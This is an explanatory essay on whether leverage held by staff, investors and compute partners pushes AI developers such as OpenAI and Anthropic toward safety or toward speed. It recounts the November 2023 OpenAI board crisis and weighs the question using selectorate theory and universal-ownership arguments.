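# Whether employee and investor leverage pushes AI developers toward safety or toward speed

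## Who has leverage over an AI developer, and how it works

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind. They need researchers and engineers with rare skills, very large sums of money, and computing power on a scale only a few firms can offer. Anyone who supplies one of these can hurt the company by withholding it. Leverage is the power to change a company's decisions by threatening to do so.

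People can have leverage over an AI developer without having legal authority over it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal right to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. Observers still disagree about whether this kind of power makes AI developers more careful or more hasty, and whether the public benefits in either case.

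Some AI developers also depend on outsiders less than others. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has its own cash and data centres, so outside investors and suppliers have little leverage over it. OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups with neither, and most of the debate about leverage concerns them.

### Staff, investors and suppliers of computing power

The most direct leverage staff have is that they can leave. One departure rarely matters much, but a large group leaving together can stop the work, and rivals are eager to hire them. Fortune (2025) described Meta recruiting researchers from OpenAI and other laboratories with nine-figure pay packages. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter on how companies with social aims shed them under pressure for profit, points out that skilled AI staff do not fear unemployment, because they would find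 new work quickly. In most trades, that fear limits threats to quit.

Staff can also stay and speak out, inside the company or in public. Their leverage is the threat to the company's reputation, which it needs to recruit, sell and deal with governments. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it had to list the risks to its business. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that these included the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Public criticism from a company's own researchers could do similar damage even if nobody resigned.

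Investors put pressure on an AI developer by refusing to fund its next round. These rounds have become so large that very few investors can fill them. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the spring of 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to put in $50 billion, while the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank put in $30 billion each. The round would have been about two-fifths smaller without Amazon, and about a quarter smaller without either Nvidia or SoftBank alone.

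Investors in an ordinary start-up have more precise ways to influence it than refusing to fund it. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, explain that venture capital firms usually insist on board seats and preferred shares, which carry privileges that common shares lack, often including a veto over major decisions. Through the board, they can hire and fire senior managers and approve budgets. If the company later has to raise money on worse terms, new investors may demand an entirely new board. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic set out to weaken these controls, which leaves their investors more reliant on refusing to provide money.

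That refusal hurts a developer less when it has more cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the company's listing papers that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. With that much cash, managers can ignore a reluctant investor for quite a while. But they can't do so forever, because Anthropic has also committed to buy computing power for what Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion, about six times what it held.

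Compute partners have the fastest-acting threat. These are the data-centre owners that supply an AI developer with computing power and often invest in it too. Altman once told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, the work would be "effectively paralyzed", and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes this remark as a measure of Microsoft's power. Microsoft was both supplier and investor, and much of its investment probably took the form of credit for computing rather than cash. Amazon also became a compute partner when OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion and that OpenAI would use 2 gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium AI chips (data-centre capacity is usually measured in electrical power).

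A compute partner that carried out its threat would also hurt itself. Microsoft's share price fell on the news of Altman's firing. A developer can also weaken the threat by finding a second supplier. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that the Amazon deal gave OpenAI computing resources beyond Microsoft's cloud.

### Why the pay comes in shares

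Many of the people and firms with leverage over an AI developer also hold equity in it, which is a share in its ownership or future profits. About 4,000 OpenAI employees receive equity, worth $1.5 million each on average, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

Young companies began paying staff with claims on future profits because they lacked cash. People with scarce skills can demand high pay, but a young company seldom earns enough to pay them in cash, and banks are unwilling to lend to a business that may not exist in three years. Founders can instead offer a share of profits that might one day be enormous, and they sometimes pay suppliers the same way. Lack of cash no longer explains the practice at a company with $131 billion in hand. Competition for staff now explains much of it, and Fore attributes OpenAI's grants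 to that competition.

Employees come to own their promised equity over time, through a process called vesting. Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that a new employee usually waits a year for the first 25 percent. OpenAI cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the wait, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). This affects employees' leverage, because someone who resigned in protest after five months would have left with no shares under the old terms but would give up less equity under the new ones.

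Even vested shares are hard to turn into cash while a company is not listed on a stock exchange. Staff can sell them through a tender offer, an arranged sale in which the buyers are typically investors. In October 2025, OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of stock in a tender offer that valued the company at $500 billion. The company itself can also be the buyer. OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026). In June 2026, Wilson reported in *AI liquidity* (2026) that staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion.

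Tender offers have opposing effects on employees' leverage. Before the sale, employees need the company to arrange it and the price to hold, so they have reason to dislike anything that frightens buyers. Once they have sold, they can afford to leave. Some prefer to wait before selling. Anthropic's staff sold less in a 2026 offer than the $5 billion to $6 billion investors were reportedly ready to buy, and 金融界 relayed one possible explanation, that they expected a better price once the company was listed.

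Investors have a tool similar to vesting called staged funding, in which they promise a sum and pay it in parts as the company meets conditions. Amazon paid OpenAI $15 billion of a promised $50 billion at the start. The other $35 billion was to follow when OpenAI either reached certain milestones or listed its shares. GeekWire, a technology news site, found that the milestone definition was blacked out in the filings. The promise would also have lapsed if the two companies' cloud partnership had ended, so OpenAI could have lost both servers and funding in a single dispute.

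The arrangement bound Amazon and OpenAI differently. Amazon could pay early whenever it liked, according to its quarterly report, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). By 31 July 2026 it had paid everything, according to *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a summary of the next quarterly report by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. Amazon then had no promised instalment left to withhold, though it still had the servers.

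Company law sets some limits on how far directors must give way to owners. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic is one. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, defines the benefit as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that the duty could lead some investors to pay less for the stock.

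The duty lets directors decide where the balance lies, and courts generally won't second-guess a decision made with care and without conflicts of interest. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the benefit. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders who hold a minimum stake can. The legal form therefore protects directors who want to resist pressure for profit, but does very little to make directors resist it.

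Employees and business partners can have leverage over a developer even with few or no voting rights, because employees can resign and partners can withhold what they supply. At Anthropic, for example, strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of stock that carries no votes, and employees are to receive a special class that votes only on a few matters.

### Strength, direction and the public interest

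People arguing about leverage tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence: how strong the leverage is, which way its holders want to push, and whether their wishes match the public's interest.

The strength of someone's leverage over an AI developer depends on how hard they are to replace, how soon their withdrawal would hurt the developer, and how much they would lose by carrying out the threat. Staff also have to act together. None of this shows whether they favor safety or speed. A workforce that can force out a board could do it to stop a dangerous release or to speed up a profitable one.

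How people are paid is a clue to whether they will push for safety or speed. Someone on a fixed salary has reason to want a steady employer, while someone with a large block of shares gains more from a gamble that succeeds. But people with shares also have convictions, friends and fears, so what they have actually asked for is better evidence than how they are paid.

Amazon's staged payment to OpenAI shows that the strength of an investor's leverage, its direction, and its effect on the public are separate questions. Amazon clearly had strong leverage while $35 billion was outstanding. That leverage seems to have pushed OpenAI toward speed, since Bloomberg described the milestone as technological and reaching it sooner would have brought the money sooner. But the milestone's definition is blacked out, so outsiders cannot be sure what the condition rewarded. Knowing how strong the leverage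 was and which way it pushed would still not settle whether the public was better off with OpenAI reaching the milestone early.

### What counts as pressure toward safety or toward speed

Pressure pushes a developer toward safety when it lengthens testing, delays risky releases or training, increases spending on safety, or strengthens overseers (people inside or outside the company who can question or block its decisions). Pressure toward speed does the reverse. Each episode can be judged by whether the pressure changed any of these things.

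An open letter with a thousand signatures doesn't meet this test unless something on the list changes afterwards. A resignation may push the company toward speed if the person who leaves was the one arguing for delay. Companies also change their plans for other reasons. If a release slips by a month after staff complain, the complaints may have caused the delay, or the model may not have been ready.

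Slower isn't always better for the public, either. A delay can prevent an accident, but it can also hold back a useful medicine or let a less careful rival take the lead. The five measures show which way a company moved, but deciding whether the move was good requires a separate argument.

Some causes that people take up in the public's name fall outside the test. Limits on military use are the clearest case. A company can refuse to let an army use its models for certain purposes and still release its next model just as soon, with no more testing than before. The stakes may still be high for the public and for the company. Nolan found that Anthropic included the Pentagon among the business risks it listed for investors. Privacy and racial bias in AI systems are similar. When staff win on such an issue, they show that their leverage is strong, and perhaps that they use it for others' benefit,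 but not that it slows development.

### Four views

There are four competing views of this leverage's overall effect. The most hopeful is that it serves the public, because employees and investors can withdraw their work or money if a company becomes reckless or abandons its mission. A second view is that it serves equity value and growth, because the suppliers of labor and capital best able to cripple a company are often those who gain most if it grows. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls these suppliers superstakeholders. A third view sees the greater danger in mission guardians, the directors or trustees whom investors did not choose and who may put the mission above returns. People who hold this view value pressure from staff and investors as a check on guardians who otherwise answer to almost nobody. The fourth is that only public authority can set the pace, because a company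 that slows down to satisfy its own people loses ground to competitors that don't.

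## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

Each of the four views has to account for Altman's firing on Friday 17 November 2023 and the deal for his return the following Wednesday, under which most of the directors lost their seats. Under the structure OpenAI had adopted four years earlier, no investor or employee had the legal power to reverse the firing.

### A board with no duty to investors

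OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its directors soon decided that donations would never pay for the computing power and staff they wanted. In 2019 they moved the work and most of the employees into a new for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. In this "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019), investors and employees could earn returns only up to a limit they negotiated in advance. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion. Any further returns would go to the nonprofit.

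The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Its task was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is safe and benefits everyone. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its board, so the directors chose their own successors. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

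Investors knew this when they invested. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes the notice that every investor received, advising them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI's investor contract, the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (April 2023), opens with a warning that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to make one.

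Microsoft invested anyway, committing up to $13 billion in total. Fried and Reiter put its holding at 49 percent of the operating company, but that gave it no say over who sat on the nonprofit's board. Investors could not easily sue the directors either. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and that typically only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce them.

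### From the firing to the return

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's employees were waiting for a chance to sell their shares. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI is in talks to sell employee shares* (Tan, Ludlow and Miller, 2023) reported in October that the company was discussing a sale at a price that valued it at $86 billion. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was to lead the purchase. Employees might sell as much as $1 billion of stock, according to Financial Times reporting cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Valuation Could Hit $86 Billion With Share Sale*.

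On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. At noon Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman and learned that these four, a majority of the board, had fired him and removed him as a director.

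In a short public explanation published by OpenAI (2023), the directors said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. They gave no example, and people still dispute whether worries about safety lay behind the charge. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned within hours, Fortune (2023) reported.

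Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, stayed calm in public. He wrote that day in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Microsoft had a long-term agreement giving it full access to everything it needed from OpenAI, and that it remained committed to Murati and her team. In private, he spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Thrive Capital and other investors also pushed for their return.

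OpenAI's own managers were negotiating for Altman's return too. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, accused the directors of breaching their duties and told them that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Fried and Reiter quote one director's reply: "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." Employees later repeated the remark with the stronger "would" in place of "could". The reply was at least coherent under the 2019 terms, since the company existed to serve the mission. OpenAI had also written that year that it was willing to merge with another organisation to avoid an unsafe race, even if its investors then got nothing.

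On Sunday evening Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch who had long argued for more caution in AI. In a memo to staff, the four directors defended the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Soon afterwards, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

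By Monday morning a letter to the board was circulating at the company. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signatories complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, and that the way they had removed Altman and Brockman had "undermined our mission and company". They wanted the whole board to resign, two new lead independent directors to take over, and both men to return. They warned that they would otherwise leave "imminently" for Microsoft, which they said had assured them of positions for everyone. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, had heard that one of the venture capital firms helped draft the letter, so it may not have been entirely the staff's own work.

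Signatures came in all day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) cited an early count of 505. One employee then put the number at about 650 and another at 730, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023). The best figure for the final total is 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, as of the end of Monday. It comes from a Financial Times report reprinted as The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Many other accounts give only "more than 700".

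Murati signed the letter, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman three days earlier. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X. Colleagues had pressed him all weekend to change his mind. His reversal didn't bring Altman back, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four votes.

A person close to the talks told the Financial Times that those three were ready to find out whether the staff would really quit. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator and to reform the management team within 30 days, but neither promise did much to calm people. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to step down. The Decoder relayed a report that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic.

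The two sides settled overnight from Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 November. Fortune (2023) reported an agreement in principle under which Altman would return as chief executive with a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair. He was one of two people whom the staff letter had suggested as new directors. The other two board members were Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner gave up theirs. Altman regained his own seat in March 2024.

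When the changes took formal effect, Altman and Taylor wrote to staff that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that a board committee would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Altman also said that the company had not lost any employees.

### What each side could do if the talks failed

Negotiators have more leverage when they can do without a deal. The venture investors had the least, because they could not vote to remove the directors and had signed away any claim that profit came first. They looked into suing, and some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise money but would also have meant declaring their own investment worthless. Khosla had been willing to fund a new company under Altman, but as Shontell pointed out, there was no new company to fund once Altman had agreed to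 go to Microsoft.

Microsoft could do well whether Altman joined it or returned to OpenAI. "Irrespective of where Sam is, he's working with Microsoft," Nadella told Bloomberg Television on the Monday. Hiring the team would still have been expensive, as Shontell noted, because Microsoft would have had to build a research organisation around the new arrivals while perhaps still owing OpenAI billions, and it might have lost part of its earlier investment. Microsoft was open to Altman's return to OpenAI if the board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent anything similar from happening again.

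The independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, held no equity, so threats about money gave them little personal reason to give in. They could refuse to resign and wait, and the board would have won if the staff were bluffing. But if everyone who signed the letter had left, the board would have controlled a company with its name, its contracts and only 23 employees.

A board that put the mission first might have accepted even OpenAI's collapse if the departures slowed work it considered dangerous. Microsoft's offer made a slowdown much less likely, because the same people could have carried on much the same work under the same chief executive, at a company where the nonprofit's directors had no authority. The directors could still have let OpenAI collapse, but they would probably have lost what influence they had over the technology.

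The offer also gave the directors good reason to believe the staff's threat to resign. Normally, someone considering resigning in protest doesn't know how many colleagues will follow, but Microsoft's promise covered everybody and would have kept the team together under Altman. Altman later confirmed that Microsoft had been ready to take all of them if they could not achieve their "primary goal". Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, credited this guarantee with forcing the board to act.

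Other employers also made leaving easier. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. In *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, Jones (2023) described Benioff and Nadella as leading a "feeding frenzy".

The pending share sale would normally have given employees a reason to stay, but it now depended on Altman's return. Thrive had not yet sent the money and was proceeding on the assumption that he would return, while Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without him. Employees who stayed on under Shear would therefore probably have lost the sale anyway. Threatening to leave put little more at risk and could bring the sale back, though this incentive does not establish why they signed.

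The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", though they also said they would take this step "imminently" unless the board met their demands. The board gave way before anyone had to act on the threat, so it is unknown how many of the 747 would have gone to Microsoft.

The board kept legal control throughout. Its members fired Altman, appointed two interim chief executives in three days, rejected the first demands that they resign, and eventually agreed to terms under which three of them left. Microsoft, which owned nearly half of the operating company, received only a nonvoting board observer. The new directors had the same powers as the old ones, and investors still could not vote them out. A nonprofit board kept control even after OpenAI restructured in 2025.

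### The share sale goes through

In the week before the firing, sellers were privately offering blocks of OpenAI's shares at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion. The South China Morning Post reported that this market dried up on the Friday of the firing, with hundreds of millions of dollars of transactions still pending. The employees' tender offer, due to close in early December, also stalled.

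The employee share sale recovered quickly once Altman was back. Fortune (2023) reported that by late December the sale was due to close in early January at the original valuation of $86 billion, and that investors wanted more shares than employees were selling. OpenAI was already holding early talks about another funding round.

The tender offer closed in February 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) put the valuation at $86 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI valued at $80 billion after deal, NYT reports* (2024) relayed a figure of "$80 billion or more", which is compatible because it only sets a minimum. If Bloomberg's figure is right, the crisis delayed the sale by a couple of months but did not lower the price.

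OpenAI's valuation had been $29 billion in April 2023, so $80 billion was a rise of about 176 percent and $86 billion a rise of about 197 percent. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the $80 billion figure but puts the increase at "nearly 300%", perhaps because the new valuation was almost 2.8 times the old one. An employee with shares worth $1 million at the April price would have held about $2.8 million by February, assuming OpenAI had issued few new shares in between.

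## The view that dependence on staff and capital serves the public

A company that needs many people's cooperation can't do much that those people won't accept. On the hopeful view of leverage, this is true of AI developers too, because directors can ignore a public petition but can't train a model without researchers, money and servers, and some of the people who supply these will refuse to support something plainly against the common interest.

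*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or boycotting, and partly because the institutions need human work. A state that needs skilled workers has reason to pay for schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens' taxes. Their rulers can use that income to keep the elite and the army loyal, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. OpenAI's board, by contrast, turned out to depend heavily on the company's staff when it fired Sam Altman.

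### Why the number of supporters matters

Selectorate theory models this intuition by explaining policy through what leaders must do to stay in power. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest group within the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is however many voters it takes to win. In a one-party state, the winning coalition may be a few dozen generals and officials.

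The leader can spend the budget on public goods, such as national security or the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to chosen supporters. The leader keeps whatever is left, and so looks for the cheapest way to stop supporters from defecting to a rival.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, who can either spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person or divide it among the supporters the leader needs. Ten supporters would get $100 each, so they would prefer the cash. A hundred would get only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, both options are worth $20 to each of them. More generally, if the budget is R and the public good is worth v to each person, supporters prefer the public good when there are more than R/v of them.

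The gap is much wider at the scale of a large company or country. A leader with $1 billion who needs 700 supporters can give each of them about $1.4 million, and very few public goods are worth that much to one person. An equally selfish leader with the same money who needs 100 million supporters can give each of them only $10, and honest courts or clean water are easily worth more than that.

Most policies mix the two kinds of goods. An army protects everyone, but a government can award its supply contracts by public bidding or give them to friends. An AI developer can likewise fund both safety research and large share grants in the same year, so the proportion spent on each is what matters.

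Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith intend the theory to cover all kinds of organisations. In a talk transcribed in Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that they had studied corporations as well as governments. The statistical results in the talk were about countries, where larger winning coalitions went with more public goods and less corruption. Unlike a dictator's supporters, a company's supporters can usually resign safely and take their skills to a competitor, which strengthens the hopeful view.

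### Staff as an early-warning group

Employees train and test an AI model long before the public sees it, often while managers can still delay the release. If a test turns up something dangerous, the people who ran it are the first to know. They can also judge how serious it is, which most voters and many regulators could not.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that AI researchers should be taken seriously as an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them authority over policy. Earlier examples include the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Such groups persuade best when the issue is uncertain, when they can reach the people who decide, and when they act before positions have hardened. An engineer who takes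 a worrying test result to a manager before launch meets all three conditions.

A warning from staff is also more believable when they give something up to make it. A researcher who resigns over an unsafe product loses pay and perhaps unvested shares, so outsiders have better reason to listen to them than to a rival, who may simply want the product's customers.

Many staff also care about more than pay. Belfield cites a small British survey from 2019 in which 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. The survey is old and covered harm in general, not the pace of development. Relying on conscience also has a weakness, since each person who leaves on principle removes one objector from the company.

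Employees' convictions carry weight with companies because the employees are hard to replace. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that AI researchers "individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them. Belfield adds that their employers can't operate with only a few staff, and that companies selling to the public fear bad publicity. Belfield even describes staff as veto players, people who must agree to any change, based on episodes such as Google's decision in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract after some 3,000 employees objected.

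Workers' leverage also had weaknesses. Few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements could silence them even after they left. Belfield also expected universities and online courses to produce many more AI specialists, which would weaken each specialist's position unless demand grew as fast. The nine-figure pay packages that Meta offered in 2025 suggest that demand more than kept up, at least for the most sought-after researchers. But the field has grown far beyond the few conferences where everyone once met, and Belfield warned that a larger community might find it harder to act together.

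Some employees have doubted that they should carry this responsibility. Two Google staff organising against a censored search engine for China wrote in 2018 that such campaigns "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

### Investors who own a little of everything

Investors have a financial reason to want caution, because an accident that destroyed public trust in an AI developer would also destroy much of the value of its shares. But shareholders can lose only what they put in, however much damage the company does. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI developers underinvest in safety partly because a catastrophe could cost more than any one of them could pay. Others would bear the rest of the loss, so the company and its investors have too little reason to prevent it.

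Universal ownership is the idea that a widely diversified investor has a financial interest in curbing the harm one company does to others, because the investor owns shares in those companies too. *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) gives the example of someone who holds shares in both oil companies and food producers. Cutting emissions might hurt the oil shares but raise the value of the whole portfolio, if a warmer climate would cost the food producers more than the cuts would cost the oil companies.

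*Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) applies similar reasoning to index funds, which buy shares across a whole market. Such a fund loses little if one company fails, but it cannot avoid losses from a shock that hits every company at once. Its managers should therefore be wary when activist investors press a very large bank to take bigger risks, since the bank's collapse could reduce the value of the fund's other holdings.

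Suppose a risky release would add $100 billion to an AI developer's value but carries a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion in losses elsewhere. The average loss to others is $200 billion. A fund that owns 1 percent of everything would gain $1 billion from the developer and lose $2 billion on average from the rest of its holdings, so it should oppose the release.

An investor who owns 1 percent of the developer and nothing else would gain the same $1 billion. If the developer is worth $850 billion, roughly OpenAI's valuation in 2026, the investor's stake is worth $8.5 billion. Even if an accident would wipe out that stake, a 1 percent chance of one costs the investor only $85 million on average, so this investor should favour the release.

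Gordon gives another reason to think diversified owners would care less about competition among the companies they own. If Burger King takes customers from McDonald's, an index fund that owns shares in both companies gains on one and loses on the other. A fund that owned every AI developer would likewise gain little when one of them beat the others to market by a month. It would have no reason to push any of them to cut testing for the sake of market share.

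### Whether real investors fit the argument

Gosling proposes that investors ask whether reaching a goal would improve the return on their whole portfolio, and whether they have the power to reach it, before acting as universal owners. AI raises difficulties on both counts.

Whether the fund gains from the release depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody knows. In the invented example, the fund breaks even if that chance is 0.5 percent. At 0.3 percent, the average loss is $60 billion, which is less than the gain from the release, so the fund should want it. A useful model may also raise profits at thousands of other companies in the portfolio. If it added $300 billion elsewhere, a universal owner who judged only by average returns would favour the release even at the original 1 percent. Diversification makes an investor count both harms and benefits to other companies, so it can favour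 speed as well as safety.

A portfolio's returns also don't reflect much of what the public cares about. Gordon notes that the people invested in a fund have interests beyond its returns, and that wealthy households own most shares. If AI let companies pay less in wages and keep more as profit, the portfolio could do well while many workers did badly.

Few investors own a little of everything anyway. Tallarita (2021), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, examined the index funds of the three largest American fund managers and found that many of those with the biggest holdings in ExxonMobil would lose from strong climate measures that benefited society as a whole. In the invented example, owning 3 percent of the developer and 1 percent of everything else would be enough to make a fund favor the release, because it would gain $3 billion and lose $2 billion on average.

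Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, OpenAI's largest recent backers, are much further from universal ownership than that. Amazon and Nvidia also make money when AI developers use more computing power. Index funds own shares in both companies and could push them to put pressure on OpenAI, but each extra step weakens the pressure.

Even a true universal owner might not be able to do much. According to Tallarita, most companies in the world are beyond the reach of index funds because they are privately held, belong to a government, or have a dominant shareholder. Fund managers also face conflicts of interest. A manager who runs both a technology fund and a broad market fund owes duties to the customers of each, and a delay at an AI developer might hurt one group while helping the other.

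Rivals outside the portfolio can also undo the benefit. Gordon discusses this objection in the case of oil, where state-owned producers might simply pump whatever ExxonMobil did not. Suppose the danger in the invented example comes from the technology being available at all, and a state-owned rival has a three-in-four chance of releasing it anyway. Stopping the first developer would then prevent only a quarter of the $200 billion average loss, or $50 billion, at a cost of $100 billion in forgone value. The argument is stronger for AI than for oil in one respect, because a single dangerous AI release might do enormous damage, much as the failure of one large bank can, while no single oil company can cause a climate disaster by itself.

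The evidence from climate campaigns is mixed. In May 2021 the three big fund managers helped a small hedge fund elect three directors to ExxonMobil's board against management's wishes, and many people hailed this as a victory for the climate. Tallarita thinks the fund managers were more likely worried about ExxonMobil's poor results. Gordon cites research that found lower carbon emissions at companies the big fund managers engaged with, but Gosling concludes from a review of the evidence that investors can do very little to affect climate change.

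Investors have begun to ask similar questions about AI, though asking questions falls short of voting against a release. On *The Responsibility of Investing*, a podcast from Principles for Responsible Investment, the head of that investor network said AI was moving faster than the frameworks investors use to manage risk, and asked what its spread across the whole economy would mean for long-term investors.

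Some people would rather change who owns AI developers. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies building artificial general intelligence encourage wide international shareholding, under stronger corporate governance and government rules. This would give more people a stake in the gains. But selectorate theory suggests that it would not give them much control if managers still needed only a few large shareholders to stay in charge, because millions of small investors would join the selectorate without joining the winning coalition that managers have to satisfy.

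### A workforce is a small coalition

Selectorate theory also counts against the hopeful view of dependence on staff. About 4,000 OpenAI employees hold equity, which is a lot of people for a chief executive to keep happy but very few compared with the public. The theory predicts that a leader who depends on so few people will reward them mostly with private goods, and their equity, worth an average of $1.5 million each, looks very much like one. The total, about $6 billion, would come to less than a dollar each if it were shared among everyone in the world.

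The scarcity of AI researchers doesn't solve this problem. In the model, scarcity affects how much a leader must spend on supporters more than what the leader buys for them. A supporter who defects to a challenger risks being dropped after the challenger wins. The chance of keeping a place is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a leader needs ten supporters and could pick them from a thousand people, a defector has a 1 percent chance of a place under the next leader, so the current leader can spend little to keep supporters loyal. If there are only twenty people to pick from, the chance is 50 percent, and the leader has to spend much more.

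AI researchers are closer to the ten in twenty, because few people could replace them and rivals would gladly hire them. This lets them demand a great deal. But there are only a few thousand of them, so giving them shares may well be the cheapest way to satisfy them.

One reply is that staff share the world with everyone else, and no share grant protects them from a catastrophe. The strength of this reply depends on the kind of harm. In the invented example, the release raises the developer's value by about 12 percent, so an employee with $1.5 million in shares gains roughly $175,000. The possible $20 trillion loss, spread evenly over eight billion people, is $2,500 each, and a 1 percent chance of it costs each person $25 on average. Even an employee who stood to lose a hundred times as much as the average person could expect to gain far more than they lost by backing the release.

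A danger to life is different, because someone who believes that a release could kill their children may refuse any amount of money. In that case, even a small coalition will prefer the public good. Leverage should therefore work best against dangers that staff find believable and personal, and less well against losses spread thinly over strangers, such as fraud, unemployment or damage to other companies.

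People who joined for the mission may also care about strangers for their own sake. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model accounts for such conviction through a term called affinity, which covers any attachment to a leader, from friendship to shared ideology. They assume that affinity is small, because supporters who were attached enough to a leader would stay whatever the policy. Staff devoted to a company's mission might hold its chief executive to it, but they might instead trust the chief executive to say what the mission requires, so their conviction does not always help the public.

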